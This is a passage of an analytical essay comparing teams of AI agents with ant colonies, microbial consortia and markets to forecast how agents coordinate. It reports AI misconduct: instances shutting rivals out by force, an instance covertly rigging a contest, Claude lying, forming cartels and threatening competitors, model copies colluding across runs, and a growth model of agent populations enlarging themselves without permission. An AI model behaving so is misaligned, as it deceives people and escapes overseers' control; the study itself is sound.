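A willing worker still has to find out what needs doing. One way to do so is through stigmergy, or coordination through traces. In an example from *Stigmergy*, an ant that has found food lays a scent trail on the way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it. When the food runs out, they stop adding to the trail and the scent fades.

The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named the principle after watching termites build. A termite is more likely to drop its pellet of soil in some places than in others, depending on local cues such as the shape of a growing pillar or a chemical signal. Each worker thus continues what others began without a plan of the nest. Biologists have not settled which cues matter, according to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*.

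Stigmergy tells a worker where to act. Biologists most often explain which worker takes up which task with response thresholds. In the model that Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, set out, every task has a stimulus s, such as the hunger of the larvae, which rises while nobody does the task. Each ant has its own threshold θ for the task, and an idle ant that meets the stimulus starts work with probability

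P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η),

where η (eta) determines how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. Take η = 2 and a stimulus of 10. An ant with a threshold of 5 starts with probability 100/(100 + 25), or 80 percent, and an ant with a threshold of 20 with probability 100/(100 + 400), or 20 percent. The first ant does most of the feeding and looks like a specialist. If it dies, hunger grows, and once the stimulus reaches 40 the second ant also starts with a probability of 80 percent. The colony has replaced its specialist without anyone noticing the vacancy.

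In the model, the amount of work also adjusts to the need. Suppose the larvae's hunger rises by 0.6 at each step, and feeding by the whole colony would lower it by 3. Hunger then stays level when a fifth of the colony is feeding them, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If more ants are feeding them, hunger falls and fewer ants start feeding. If fewer are, hunger rises until others join in.

Ulrich and colleagues tested the model by filming and automatically tracking 120 small colonies of clonal raider ants. If ants differed only in their thresholds, mixing two types in one colony should have made the types behave less alike. This happened when the types differed in body size, but ants of two different genetic lines became more alike when mixed, and mixing young ants with old ones had no clear effect. The model fitted all the results only after the researchers also let ants differ in how efficiently they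 worked and let larvae differ in how much care they demanded.

But near-identical ants do specialize. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found that some workers in clonal colonies consistently did more of the defending, probably because their response thresholds differed, and that the division was sharper in larger colonies. Experience may create some of these differences. *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* describes earlier work in which clonal raider ants' individual experiences led to a lasting division of labour, though according to the paper those ants may not all have been true clones. In the experiments by Takata and colleagues and by Anthropic, agents that started with identical instructions drifted into specialties. This may have happened in a similar way, since each agent had soon read and done different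 things.

### Ants and people in the same maze

Ants and people are unusual in cooperating to carry loads much larger than themselves, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues could give both species the same problem in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes the design. Participants had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits, in a maze scaled to their size. The ants, which mistook the load for food, worked alone, in groups of about 7 or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. In some trials, the people wore surgical masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate little better than the ants.

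The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that individual people easily outperformed individual ants, but that ants improved greatly in groups. A large group of ants kept going in the direction it had taken and so avoided repeating its mistakes, which amounted to a short-term memory that single ants did not show. Groups of people who could talk did about as well as their average member would have done alone. Groups of people who couldn't communicate freely did worse than individuals, and the slowest of these groups did worse than the best groups of ants.

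Ofer Feinerman, who heads the laboratory, credits the ants' success to their common interests as sisters. The experiment didn't test that explanation, because no ants had conflicting interests and the people also all wanted to get the load through. His laboratory's explanation of the human result is more useful here. People set aside their own well-considered opinions to go along with the group, so the group tried the most obvious moves first.

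Agents in Anthropic's groups of four failed in much the same way as the people in this maze, dropping decisive facts once the others agreed. A group can talk a capable individual out of a good plan, which is less of a risk for ants because each ant plans very little. On problems that need careful reasoning, groups of language-model agents may therefore behave more like the people than like the ants. This inference rests on one puzzle and one ant species, and only about 1 percent of ant species carry large loads together.

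### Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's reply

The best-known argument that copied minds would form colonies, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), predates today's AI agents. It concerns emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

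Shulman suggested that the owner of an emulation could raise its productivity by saving it when it was rested and alert, starting a copy for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The owner could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, while emulations that cared about their own survival would resist. Regular deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because a fresh copy would replace each member before its experiences could change what it cared about.

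He does not assume that copies would automatically care about one another. An emulation might care about its copies even if they didn't care about each other, but it would have a reason to train itself before copying so that they did.

Shulman also argued that competition would favor superorganisms. If anyone could make more emulations, wages would fall until they barely paid for the computers, and even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. One country could forbid them, but Shulman expected economies of emulations to double within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon dominate those that didn't. That country might also be more willing to fight. A war that killed 90 percent of the winning side would be a disaster for individuals who wanted to live, but a superorganism could replace its losses by copying.

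The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Shulman had combined two arguments. The abstract argument is that evolution generally leads to superorganisms, because shared values make coordination easier and take little to maintain. The concrete argument is that emulations in particular can share values easily and would benefit greatly from doing so.

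Hanson responds to the abstract argument by pointing out that successful organisms and organizations enforce much more loyalty on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, than on a large one, as in a species or a nation. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances also tend to drift apart in their values, and finding and correcting the drift may take a lot of resources. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that groups with shared values would be somewhat larger than they are now.

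Hanson's main objection to the concrete argument is that property rights and contracts would deliver most of the same gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on what each copy would own and that a copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from unrelated emulations, and applying those rights among copies would cost little more. Hanson also doubts that a group of short-lived copies could innovate, since there may be no easy way to merge what each has learned into one mind. He grants that copies of one intensely trained emulation might fill a whole range of jobs and would coordinate a bit more easily.

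Hanson is right to separate the two arguments, and the abstract one is weaker. Insects fit his pattern, since colonies of the same species commonly compete no matter how loyal their workers are. The concrete argument depends on competition between emulations that accept deletion and those that don't, and AI agents mostly don't compete in this way. Companies already start an instance for one task and end it afterwards, whatever model they use, so accepting deletion gives a model little advantage over others.

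Companies and customers select AI agents for usefulness to themselves. If a buyer and a seller negotiate through two instances of the same model, each wants an agent that takes their side. A model whose copies favoured each other would lose both customers. In this respect AI agents are more like farm animals, bred for what they do for people, than like wild ants. Shulman's argument would be stronger if agents could earn money, rent computers and copy themselves without anyone choosing them, because selection would then favour whatever helped a group of copies to multiply.

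Hanson's doubt about merging applies less to AI agents than to emulations, because agents can write down what they learn for other instances to read, and a company can train its next model on the work of many instances at once. His remark that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly has held up better.

### Copies with different goals

The step from "identical copies" to "one colony" is open to direct test, and Anthropic's experiment with three instances rewriting one program in three different languages comes close to one. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It let each episode run for four hours and recorded how the conflict ended:

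- by force, when one instance shut the others out;
- in passivity, when all but one gave up;
- in a truce, when all three agreed to a settlement;
- or not at all within the time.

Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, unlike the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But the more capable models still sometimes used force before agreeing. In some Mythos episodes, one instance first won by force, and the three instances later undid this and made peace.

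The instances didn't stand aside for one another once it was clear that only one could succeed, though two of them should have if copying weights had the effect that relatedness has in a colony of clones. Hamilton's rule explains why. Clonal ants help their sisters because, over many generations, lineages that helped left more descendants, not because they notice the resemblance. Nobody had selected these models for giving way to their own copies. Relatedness also measures only similarity above the population's average, and in a population of one model no instance is closer to another than to the rest.

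Some of the Mythos 5 truces looked more like Hanson's contracts than like a superorganism. The instances agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest and to let the winner keep the program. The instance assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. When it won, the others conceded. Agents with a single shared aim would have had no reason to look for measures that favoured one of them.

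Another of Anthropic's experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. Although the agents could talk to one another, their similarity led them all to settle on the same strategy and defect at the same time instead of cooperating. This lowered everyone's reward.

Copies of a model can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes security tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Mythos 5 from separate runs coordinated through public code repositories. Since copies can either conflict or collude, a forecaster who knows only that two agents run on the same model has little basis for predicting which they will do.

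### Training as a substitute for relatedness

Reward may be a closer counterpart to relatedness than shared weights are. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on the whole team's performance, training can reinforce an action that sets back one agent's own work but helps the team overall.

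The parallel with Hamilton's rule is exact if each agent's reward is its own score plus w times a teammate's score. An action that lowers the agent's score by c points and raises the teammate's by b points then increases the agent's reward if wb > c, so w takes the place of r. The table uses the same numbers as the ant example, c = 2 and b = 3.

| Weight on the teammate's score (w) | How the developer rewards agents | Change in the helper's reward |
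|---|---|---|
| 1 | For the team's total, as if they were clones | +1 |
| 0.5 | Half as much for the teammate's score as for their own, as if they were siblings | −0.5 |
| 0 | Only for their own score | −2 |
| −1 | For beating the other agent | −5 |

Real training is more complicated than this formula, but the formula shows why joint training need not produce loyalty. If the developer rewards each instance for its own score, the instances can learn to compete even though they share every weight throughout training.

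Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents together more often. At the time, developers mostly coordinated agents by writing roles into their instructions. Anthropic's research tool, for example, had a search agent and a citations agent, and its instructions fixed how many agents to start for a given kind of question. Epoch AI expected such rules to disappear, much as people had stopped telling models to "think step by step" once models were trained to do so. Models trained together would decide how many agents to start, how to split a task and how to handle conflicts. The forecast covered the next one to two years. Epoch AI was much less certain about what would follow, when agents from different companies with competing interests would meet.

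A year later, Anderson found public evidence of only one kind of joint training, in which developers train a model to work as a subagent that takes its task from a directing agent. OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents in an incident that July. Anderson thinks it now matters a great deal how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group gives it. He adds that limits on message length may push jointly trained agents towards shorthand that people cannot easily read.

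He expects different problems when developers reward each agent for its individual contribution to a joint result. Such agents have reason to let others do the work, exaggerate their own part and hide what they have done so that nobody else can claim it. Open competition is worse. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened competitors. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

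These observations fit the table fairly well, since agents deferred when the team's result counted and competed when individual results counted. But the observations come from a few incidents and from companies' own accounts of their training, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other differences in training. Ants are loyal to one colony of relatives, whereas a model that has learned to help its teammates may help any agent that presents itself as one. Ants can be fooled in a similar way. The caterpillars of certain blue butterflies imitate ant larvae, and worker ants carry them home and feed them.

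### A compiler built through shared files

Coordination through traces depends much less on agents resembling ants than loyalty does. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 that relied almost entirely on traces. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into instructions for a processor. No agent directed the others, and they couldn't send each other messages. They shared only a code repository, where each agent stored its finished work.

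An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software rejected the later claim and that agent had to choose again. After finishing a task, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. A new session with no memory of the last one then took its place, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on progress in the repository. They often recorded approaches that had failed. Each new agent could see from the state of the work how to continue, as the termites could with their pillar.

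The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, although for one it needed an existing compiler to handle the code for an early stage of start-up.

The method worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to build the Linux kernel. Building the kernel is one huge task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, achieving no more than one agent would have.

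The threshold model suggests why Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug. Ants spread out over several tasks because they differ in their thresholds and have several stimuli to respond to. Carlini's agents had the same model and the same general instructions, and the kernel presented them all with a single stimulus. He changed the stimulus by having GCC, a widely used compiler, build a random selection of most of the kernel's files, leaving only the rest to the agents' compiler. Different agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again.

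Two other details limit the resemblance to a colony. Carlini gave several agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation, so only part of the division of labour arose by itself. Late in the project, new features also kept breaking old ones, until he added automatic tests with strict rules to stop agents from submitting code that did this. The tests served roughly the same purpose as policing among ants, but a person had to notice the need and add them. Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The equivalents in ants evolved over tens of millions of years.

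### How well the comparison fits

| Feature | Insect colony | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal sharing | High for life, though workers may still try to breed | Set by instructions and training, and can change with the next task |
| Member similarity | Sisters, or near-clones in a few species, with varied thresholds | Very high among instances of one model until their information diverges |
| Unit of selection | Largely the colony | Largely the model, and the team where training rewards the team's result |
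| Communication cost | Low, but only for simple signals | Low for a short note, high for the full background to a task |
| Enforcement | Workers police one another | A company controls them from outside, and agents with the right permissions can stop others |
| Entry and exit | Colonies raise workers over weeks, and workers live for months or years | Companies can start and end instances within minutes |

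Insect colonies and populations of AI agents differ most in goal sharing and the unit of selection, the two features that produce self-sacrifice in insects. Biology therefore gives little support to forecasts that agents will be loyal to their copies. A forecaster has no good reason to expect less conflict between two companies' agents just because they use the same model. How the developer distributed reward during training and whether the agents' current instructions are compatible are better evidence. OpenAI's agents in the July incident called themselves a "swarm", but the name does not show that the causes of cooperation in a real swarm were present.

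The comparison with insect colonies is considerably stronger for leaderless coordination, because traces in a shared environment can guide any worker able to read them, related or not. Agents can also leave more informative traces than an ant's scent trail, such as a note in a repository explaining why an approach failed. A forecaster can reasonably expect large teams of agents to do without managers when the work splits into many pieces that can be checked separately, as Carlini's tests did. On work like the kernel, identical agents will probably get in one another's way until a person, a directing agent or a better-designed set of tests divides the problem for them.

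Even clonal ants attack nestmates whose breeding harms the colony, which suggests that identical agents with a common goal may also need ways to stop a member whose work damages everyone else's. It is less certain that agents will develop such checks themselves. Ants evolved policing because colonies that had it did better than those that didn't, and agents will have a comparable history only if developers train or select whole teams by their results.

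## Microbial consortia

A microbial consortium is a group of different microbes that live together and use one another's products, with no common owner and no plan. Soil, seawater and the human gut contain such groups. Consortia resemble agents from different companies more closely than ant colonies or firms do, because ant workers are relatives and a firm's staff share an employer, while these agents may have neither tie.

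A forecaster who starts with microbial consortia as a reference class would expect agents to become dependent on one another without anyone deciding they should. Biologists know several ways this happens among microbes, but they disagree about how often microbes benefit one another.

### Living on what others release

In cross-feeding, one microbe consumes a substance that another releases. The exchange can run both ways, which *Competition and cooperation* gives as an example of cooperation between species. AI agents do something similar when one uses another's output as input, which is routine in teams that people design. Cross-feeding between agents with different owners and no agreement would be a closer match, but it is hard to confirm on a platform such as Moltbook, where users may be steering their agents.

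Some products benefit every cell nearby, and biologists call these public goods. Iron dissolves poorly in water that contains oxygen, so many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and keep it dissolved. Cells that make no siderophores can use this iron too.

A strain that benefits from a public good without helping to produce it can outgrow the strains that do. Cells of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a structure in which most become a stalk and never divide again, while others become spores. Some mutants rarely join the stalk, so they produce more than their share of the spores. As these mutants spread, the whole population can produce fewer spores.

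Testing a shared program is a public good for a team of agents, and the coders that Srinivasan and colleagues studied did too little of it. A coder that skipped the tests didn't multiply at its teammates' expense, so skipping them wasn't exploitation in the biological sense.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

A microbe that uses a neighbour's product can become permanently dependent on it. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* that microbes tend to lose burdensome functions that their neighbours perform for them. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid but someone must end up with.

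Morris and colleagues' main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the sea. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and within a few hours sterile seawater can accumulate enough of it to kill a pure culture of the microbe. Yet none of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2012 contained *katG*, a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide. Other microbes have the enzyme, and because peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, a cell that removes peroxide from its interior also removes it from the water around it. Morris and colleagues call such a function leaky.

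A mutant that has lost the gene can spread if

B > C,

where B is the share of a scarce resource that the loss saves, and C is the share of growth that the mutant gives up because its neighbours don't fully replace the function. Doing without the enzyme saves *Prochlorococcus* about 0.2 percent of its iron, so B is 0.002 where iron limits growth. In the simplest version of the model, C equals the shortfall in protection. If the neighbours supply 99.9 percent of the protection a cell needs, C is 0.001 and the loss pays. At 99 percent, C is 0.01 and it doesn't.

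Morris and colleagues calculate that mutants with a saving of 0.2 percent would make up 99 percent of the world's *Prochlorococcus*, some 10²⁵ cells, in under 125 years. The loss stops before the function disappears from the community, because peroxide builds up as helpers become rare, which raises C until it equals B.

The helpers aren't making a sacrifice, since they would destroy peroxide for their own sake anyway. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* therefore calls them "passive helpers" rather than cooperators. They may even benefit if they feed on carbon that *Prochlorococcus* produces. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* explains that the dependence can become mutual if a community has several leaky functions and different species lose different ones.

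Newer evidence supports the hypothesis but also limits when it applies. According to *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, biologists have since seen the process evolve in the laboratory. But *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* found that *E. coli* mutants unable to make an amino acid usually grew poorly beside normal cells, which leaked too little of it. The mutants gained an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

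The equivalent among agents would be an owner removing a tool or skill from an agent because other agents already supply the result. Agents already depend on others when they call their tools, but the hypothesis is about losing an ability, and that agents will lose abilities this way is still a conjecture. An instance saves nothing by forgetting what is in its weights, so the pressure to lose abilities applies mainly to things that cost money to keep, such as tools, subscriptions and long instructions. Owners can also require a password or payment for a tool, whereas a microbe that cleans the water cannot keep its neighbors from benefiting. This kind of dependence is therefore most likely where results are public, as with shared code.

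### Signals and borrowed genes

Many bacteria use quorum sensing to change their behavior when they are crowded together. Each cell steadily releases a small amount of a signal molecule, which drifts away from scattered cells but accumulates around crowded ones. Above a certain concentration, the cells all switch on the same genes. *Vibrio fischeri*, for example, glows when packed into the light organ of a squid but not when scattered in the open sea. Quorum sensing lets cells avoid spending energy on activities that work only when many cells do them.

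An equivalent agent would start a course of action only once it detected enough other agents. The closest behaviour researchers have measured is a tendency to follow the majority, which depends on how many agents favour an option, not how many are present.

Bacteria can also acquire genes from unrelated cells, so a useful ability can spread without the cells that first had it multiplying. The *katG* gene has moved between lineages many times and has reached organisms other than bacteria. *Prochlorococcus* seems to pick up foreign genes as readily as many other bacteria do, so Morris and colleagues take its lack of *katG* as a sign that regaining the gene would bring no net benefit.

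For agents, the counterpart is a copied prompt, skill file or technique. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the July incident shared what they had discovered about security flaws on a message board they had made. Copying is easier for agents than for bacteria, because written instructions can work for any model that can read them and has the necessary tools. Mistakes can spread in the same way.

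### Do microbes mostly compete?

Two experiments seem to disagree about whether bacterial species grow better together. In the first, published in 2012, Foster and Bell grew bacteria from water-filled tree holes in communities with different numbers of species and measured each community's productivity. In the great majority of pairs, the species did worse together than their separate growth would suggest, and larger mixtures showed no strong extra benefit. MicroBites' *Competition is the rule in culturable microbes* (2021) reports that Foster and Bell suggested an explanation: helping another species rarely benefits the helper when their encounters are brief and unreliable.

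Kehe, Ortiz and colleagues (2021), in *Positive interactions are common among culturable bacteria*, measured 180,408 interactions among 20 soil bacteria in 40 carbon environments, using a device that grows bacteria together in tiny droplets. They found positive effects in more than 40 percent of cases. Strains that could not grow alone nearly always benefited from strongly growing neighbours.

The main reason for the disagreement is what each team counted. Foster and Bell's figure of under 10 percent covered only pairs in which both species gained. They measured the output of whole communities, so they could not rule out cases where one species gained at the other's expense. Kehe and colleagues counted any pair in which at least one species gained, and most of their positive cases were parasitism. Palmer and Foster, in *Bacterial species rarely work together*, applied the stricter definition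 to several studies:

| Source of the bacteria | Pairs in which both species gained |
|---|---|
| Tree holes (Foster and Bell) | Under 10% |
| Soil (Kehe and colleagues) | 5% |
| Mouse gut | None of 66 |
| Human gut | About 6% |
| Nematode worms | About 2% |

Foster and Palmer seem to be right about mutual benefit. Foster is a party to the dispute, but the 5 percent figure comes from the other side's data. The study designs also differed in other ways. MicroBites' *Positive news on the social life of bacteria* (2021) points out that Foster and Bell tested only one environment. *Competition and cooperation* notes that even among studies of the human gut, results still conflict on whether competition or cooperation dominates.

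Whether microbial species help or harm one another can also depend on conditions. Palmer and Foster describe a small community in toxic metalworking fluid where several species helped one another, but their interactions became more negative when researchers added nutrients or more species. Among bacteria from fruit fly guts, nearly all positive effects between pairs became negative once the community was as diverse as it is in nature.

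This dispute also affects forecasters who compare AI agents to microbes. Suppose one company's agent regularly uses results that another company's agent publishes, and gives nothing back. Kehe and colleagues would count this as a positive interaction, but Foster and Bell would not count it as cooperation. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything these agents will do and still disagree about whether "most interactions will be positive", so a usable forecast has to specify which agents must gain for an interaction to count as positive.

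Biology is a somewhat better guide to which agents will clash. Kehe and colleagues found positive effects mainly between strains that consumed different sources of carbon. Palmer and Foster note that bacteria often aim their toxins at other strains of their own species, which need the same food and space. Carlini's identical agents also clashed when they all worked on one bug. Agents with different tools and information have more to offer one another than agents that need the same thing.

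### A critical size for growth

A population's size can also affect how well its members do. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now use the term "Allee effect" for cases where members do better in a larger population. They call the effect strong if the population shrinks when it is below some critical size and grows when it is above that size.

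Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to a population of AI agents that tries to enlarge itself without permission, either by getting computing resources for new agents or by recruiting agents that are already running. Let N be the number of agents. In each interval of length τ, they make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, or κN in all, so the expected gain is κNp(N). Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, or μN, as their budgets run out or people shut them down. Subtracting losses from gains gives

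τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success regardless of population size, so size would not affect whether the population grew.

Cooperation changes this if it makes success more likely in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Every further level of the search solves the same fraction of the remaining failures but multiplies the work, and they assume that the group's useful work is proportional to N. From this they derive

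p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate in a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much the group gains from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 percent, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table shows the expected change for κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, values that fit the example.

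| Agents | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net change per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 | −4.4 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 | +21 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 | +816 |

A company that tested only 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of 1,000 would shrink too. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has published results on security-related tasks only for teams of at most 16 agents, although it ran around 10,000 on Navier–Stokes.

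The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to β. When Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results on one security test, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With those values, the critical size in the example would range from about 1,780 down to about 88. Each fit used only three group sizes, and the test did not involve adding agents.

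The equation also rests on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- Each agent faces the same risk of loss in a large population as in a small one, although a large one might be easier to detect.
- Computing resources and agents to recruit don't run out.
- A successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the number already there.
- Members can divide the search and pool what they find.

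The last assumption may fail before the others. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports an experiment in which results got worse beyond a certain number of agents. But Crawley and Tanaka cite work by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software kept rising up to 1,024 agents. In a variant of the model where crowding eventually reduces the group's useful work, the example population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

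The equation forecasts size but not structure. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its subagents as one member if the agents act as one system, and they allow members to pool discoveries through a central controller or a shared memory. A hierarchy and a leaderless crowd could therefore have the same growth curve.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

Pooling work usually requires some agreement, which may be harder to reach in large groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) studied this with groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each group used one of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families.

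Each agent began with one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' current choices, and asked it to choose which option to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

Most models followed the majority anyway, and one formula described nearly all of them. If m is an option's lead as a share of the group, an agent picks that option with probability

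P = ½[1 + tanh(bm)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and b is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. With 60 of 100 agents in favour, m is 0.2. An agent with b = 0.5 then joins the majority 55 percent of the time, which is less than the majority's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. With b = 3 it joins 77 percent of the time, and the lead grows. The turning point is b = 1. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that line up with one another.

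Complete agreement needs a stronger force, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force also weakened as the group grew, so agreement became extremely unlikely above a certain group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. More capable models generally had higher limits. All of these models are now old, so current ones may well agree in larger groups.

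De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents didn't have to divide up work, and neither option was wrong. When the researchers labelled the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", so even slightly meaningful labels can outweigh the majority's influence.

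A larger group may be less likely to agree, but its choice can be easier to predict when it does. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in pairs and rewarded them when both chose the same word from a set of two. The agents remembered their last five meetings. The researchers simulated the larger populations using recorded probabilities of each model's answers. Nearly all populations agreed, and above a certain size they always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

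The group's choice sometimes differed from its members' individual preferences. When choosing between the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A forecaster therefore can't work out a group's convention by questioning one agent, or safely extrapolate from a very small group.

These limits on agreement could also weaken the growth model. If 600 agents had to agree on a plan but could do so only in groups of 80, every group would be below the critical size of 463, even though the whole population was above it. The limits may not apply, however, because choosing a letter is a very different task from searching for resources together.

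### Which populations resemble a consortium

The usefulness of this comparison depends on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone can enforce rules on them. Species in a consortium have no common goal, and nothing outside them assigns work or settles disputes, though bacteria can poison their rivals. A team of agents inside one company has a common task and an owner who can stop any member, so firms are a better guide to it. Consortia are more informative about agents with different owners that meet on a public platform. Even these agents, unlike bacteria, have owners who can withdraw them or restrict their tools.

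What agents could gain from one another depends on how similar they are. Cross-feeding works because species differ in what they consume and produce. A population of identical instances has less to exchange, unless their tools, information or permissions differ. Agents can also describe new methods to one another in detail, while microbes affect one another mostly through chemicals with a few fixed effects. Useful techniques could therefore spread among agents much faster than genes spread among bacteria.

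Selection in a consortium acts mainly on individual cells and their descendants, not on the community. Companies similarly keep or drop their own agents according to what those agents do for them, not for the wider population. This is the strongest reason to take the Black Queen hypothesis seriously for agents, since each company could save money by relying on a service it hopes someone else will maintain. A company can make that decision in an afternoon, and a supplier can shut down just as quickly, before natural selection or its equivalent can restore the missing function.

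Microbes multiply by themselves, so they are a closer match than employees for how fast the number of agents can change. But people still start most agents, and how many they start depends on budgets and demand. The growth equation applies only where agents can add to their own numbers. For most commercial populations, a forecaster would learn more from the owners' spending plans.

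## Markets

Unlike microbes, agents with different owners can coordinate by agreeing on a price and paying one another. Prices let people cooperate without sharing a goal or an employer, so markets are a natural reference class for agents that belong to different companies. A forecaster who uses this class would expect agents to bargain, specialize in whatever earns the most, and work without a common manager.

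### How prices coordinate

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices help a society make good use of knowledge scattered among many buyers and sellers, each of whom knows only their own costs or wants. Suppose frost destroys half of a region's coffee crop. The price of coffee rises, and cafés that can easily switch to tea buy less coffee, which leaves more for the others. The café owners don't have to know about the frost, and nobody has to find out which cafés need coffee most.

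In a firm, a manager would handle a shortage by collecting the facts and deciding who goes without. Coase thought this worthwhile only where it costs less than trading. It also requires honest reports and a manager who can process them all. A market needs neither, because buyers show how much they want something by what they will pay.

Economists judge a market by its efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders realize. If a buyer would pay up to $10 for something that costs the seller $6, a sale creates a gain of $4, whatever price they agree on. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, describes two classic experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had people haggle in private, and they missed many of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith had traders announce their offers publicly in a continuous double auction, in which buyers raise their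 bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid meets an asking price. Prices soon approached the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers will supply, although no trader knew that price.

### Traders that bid at random

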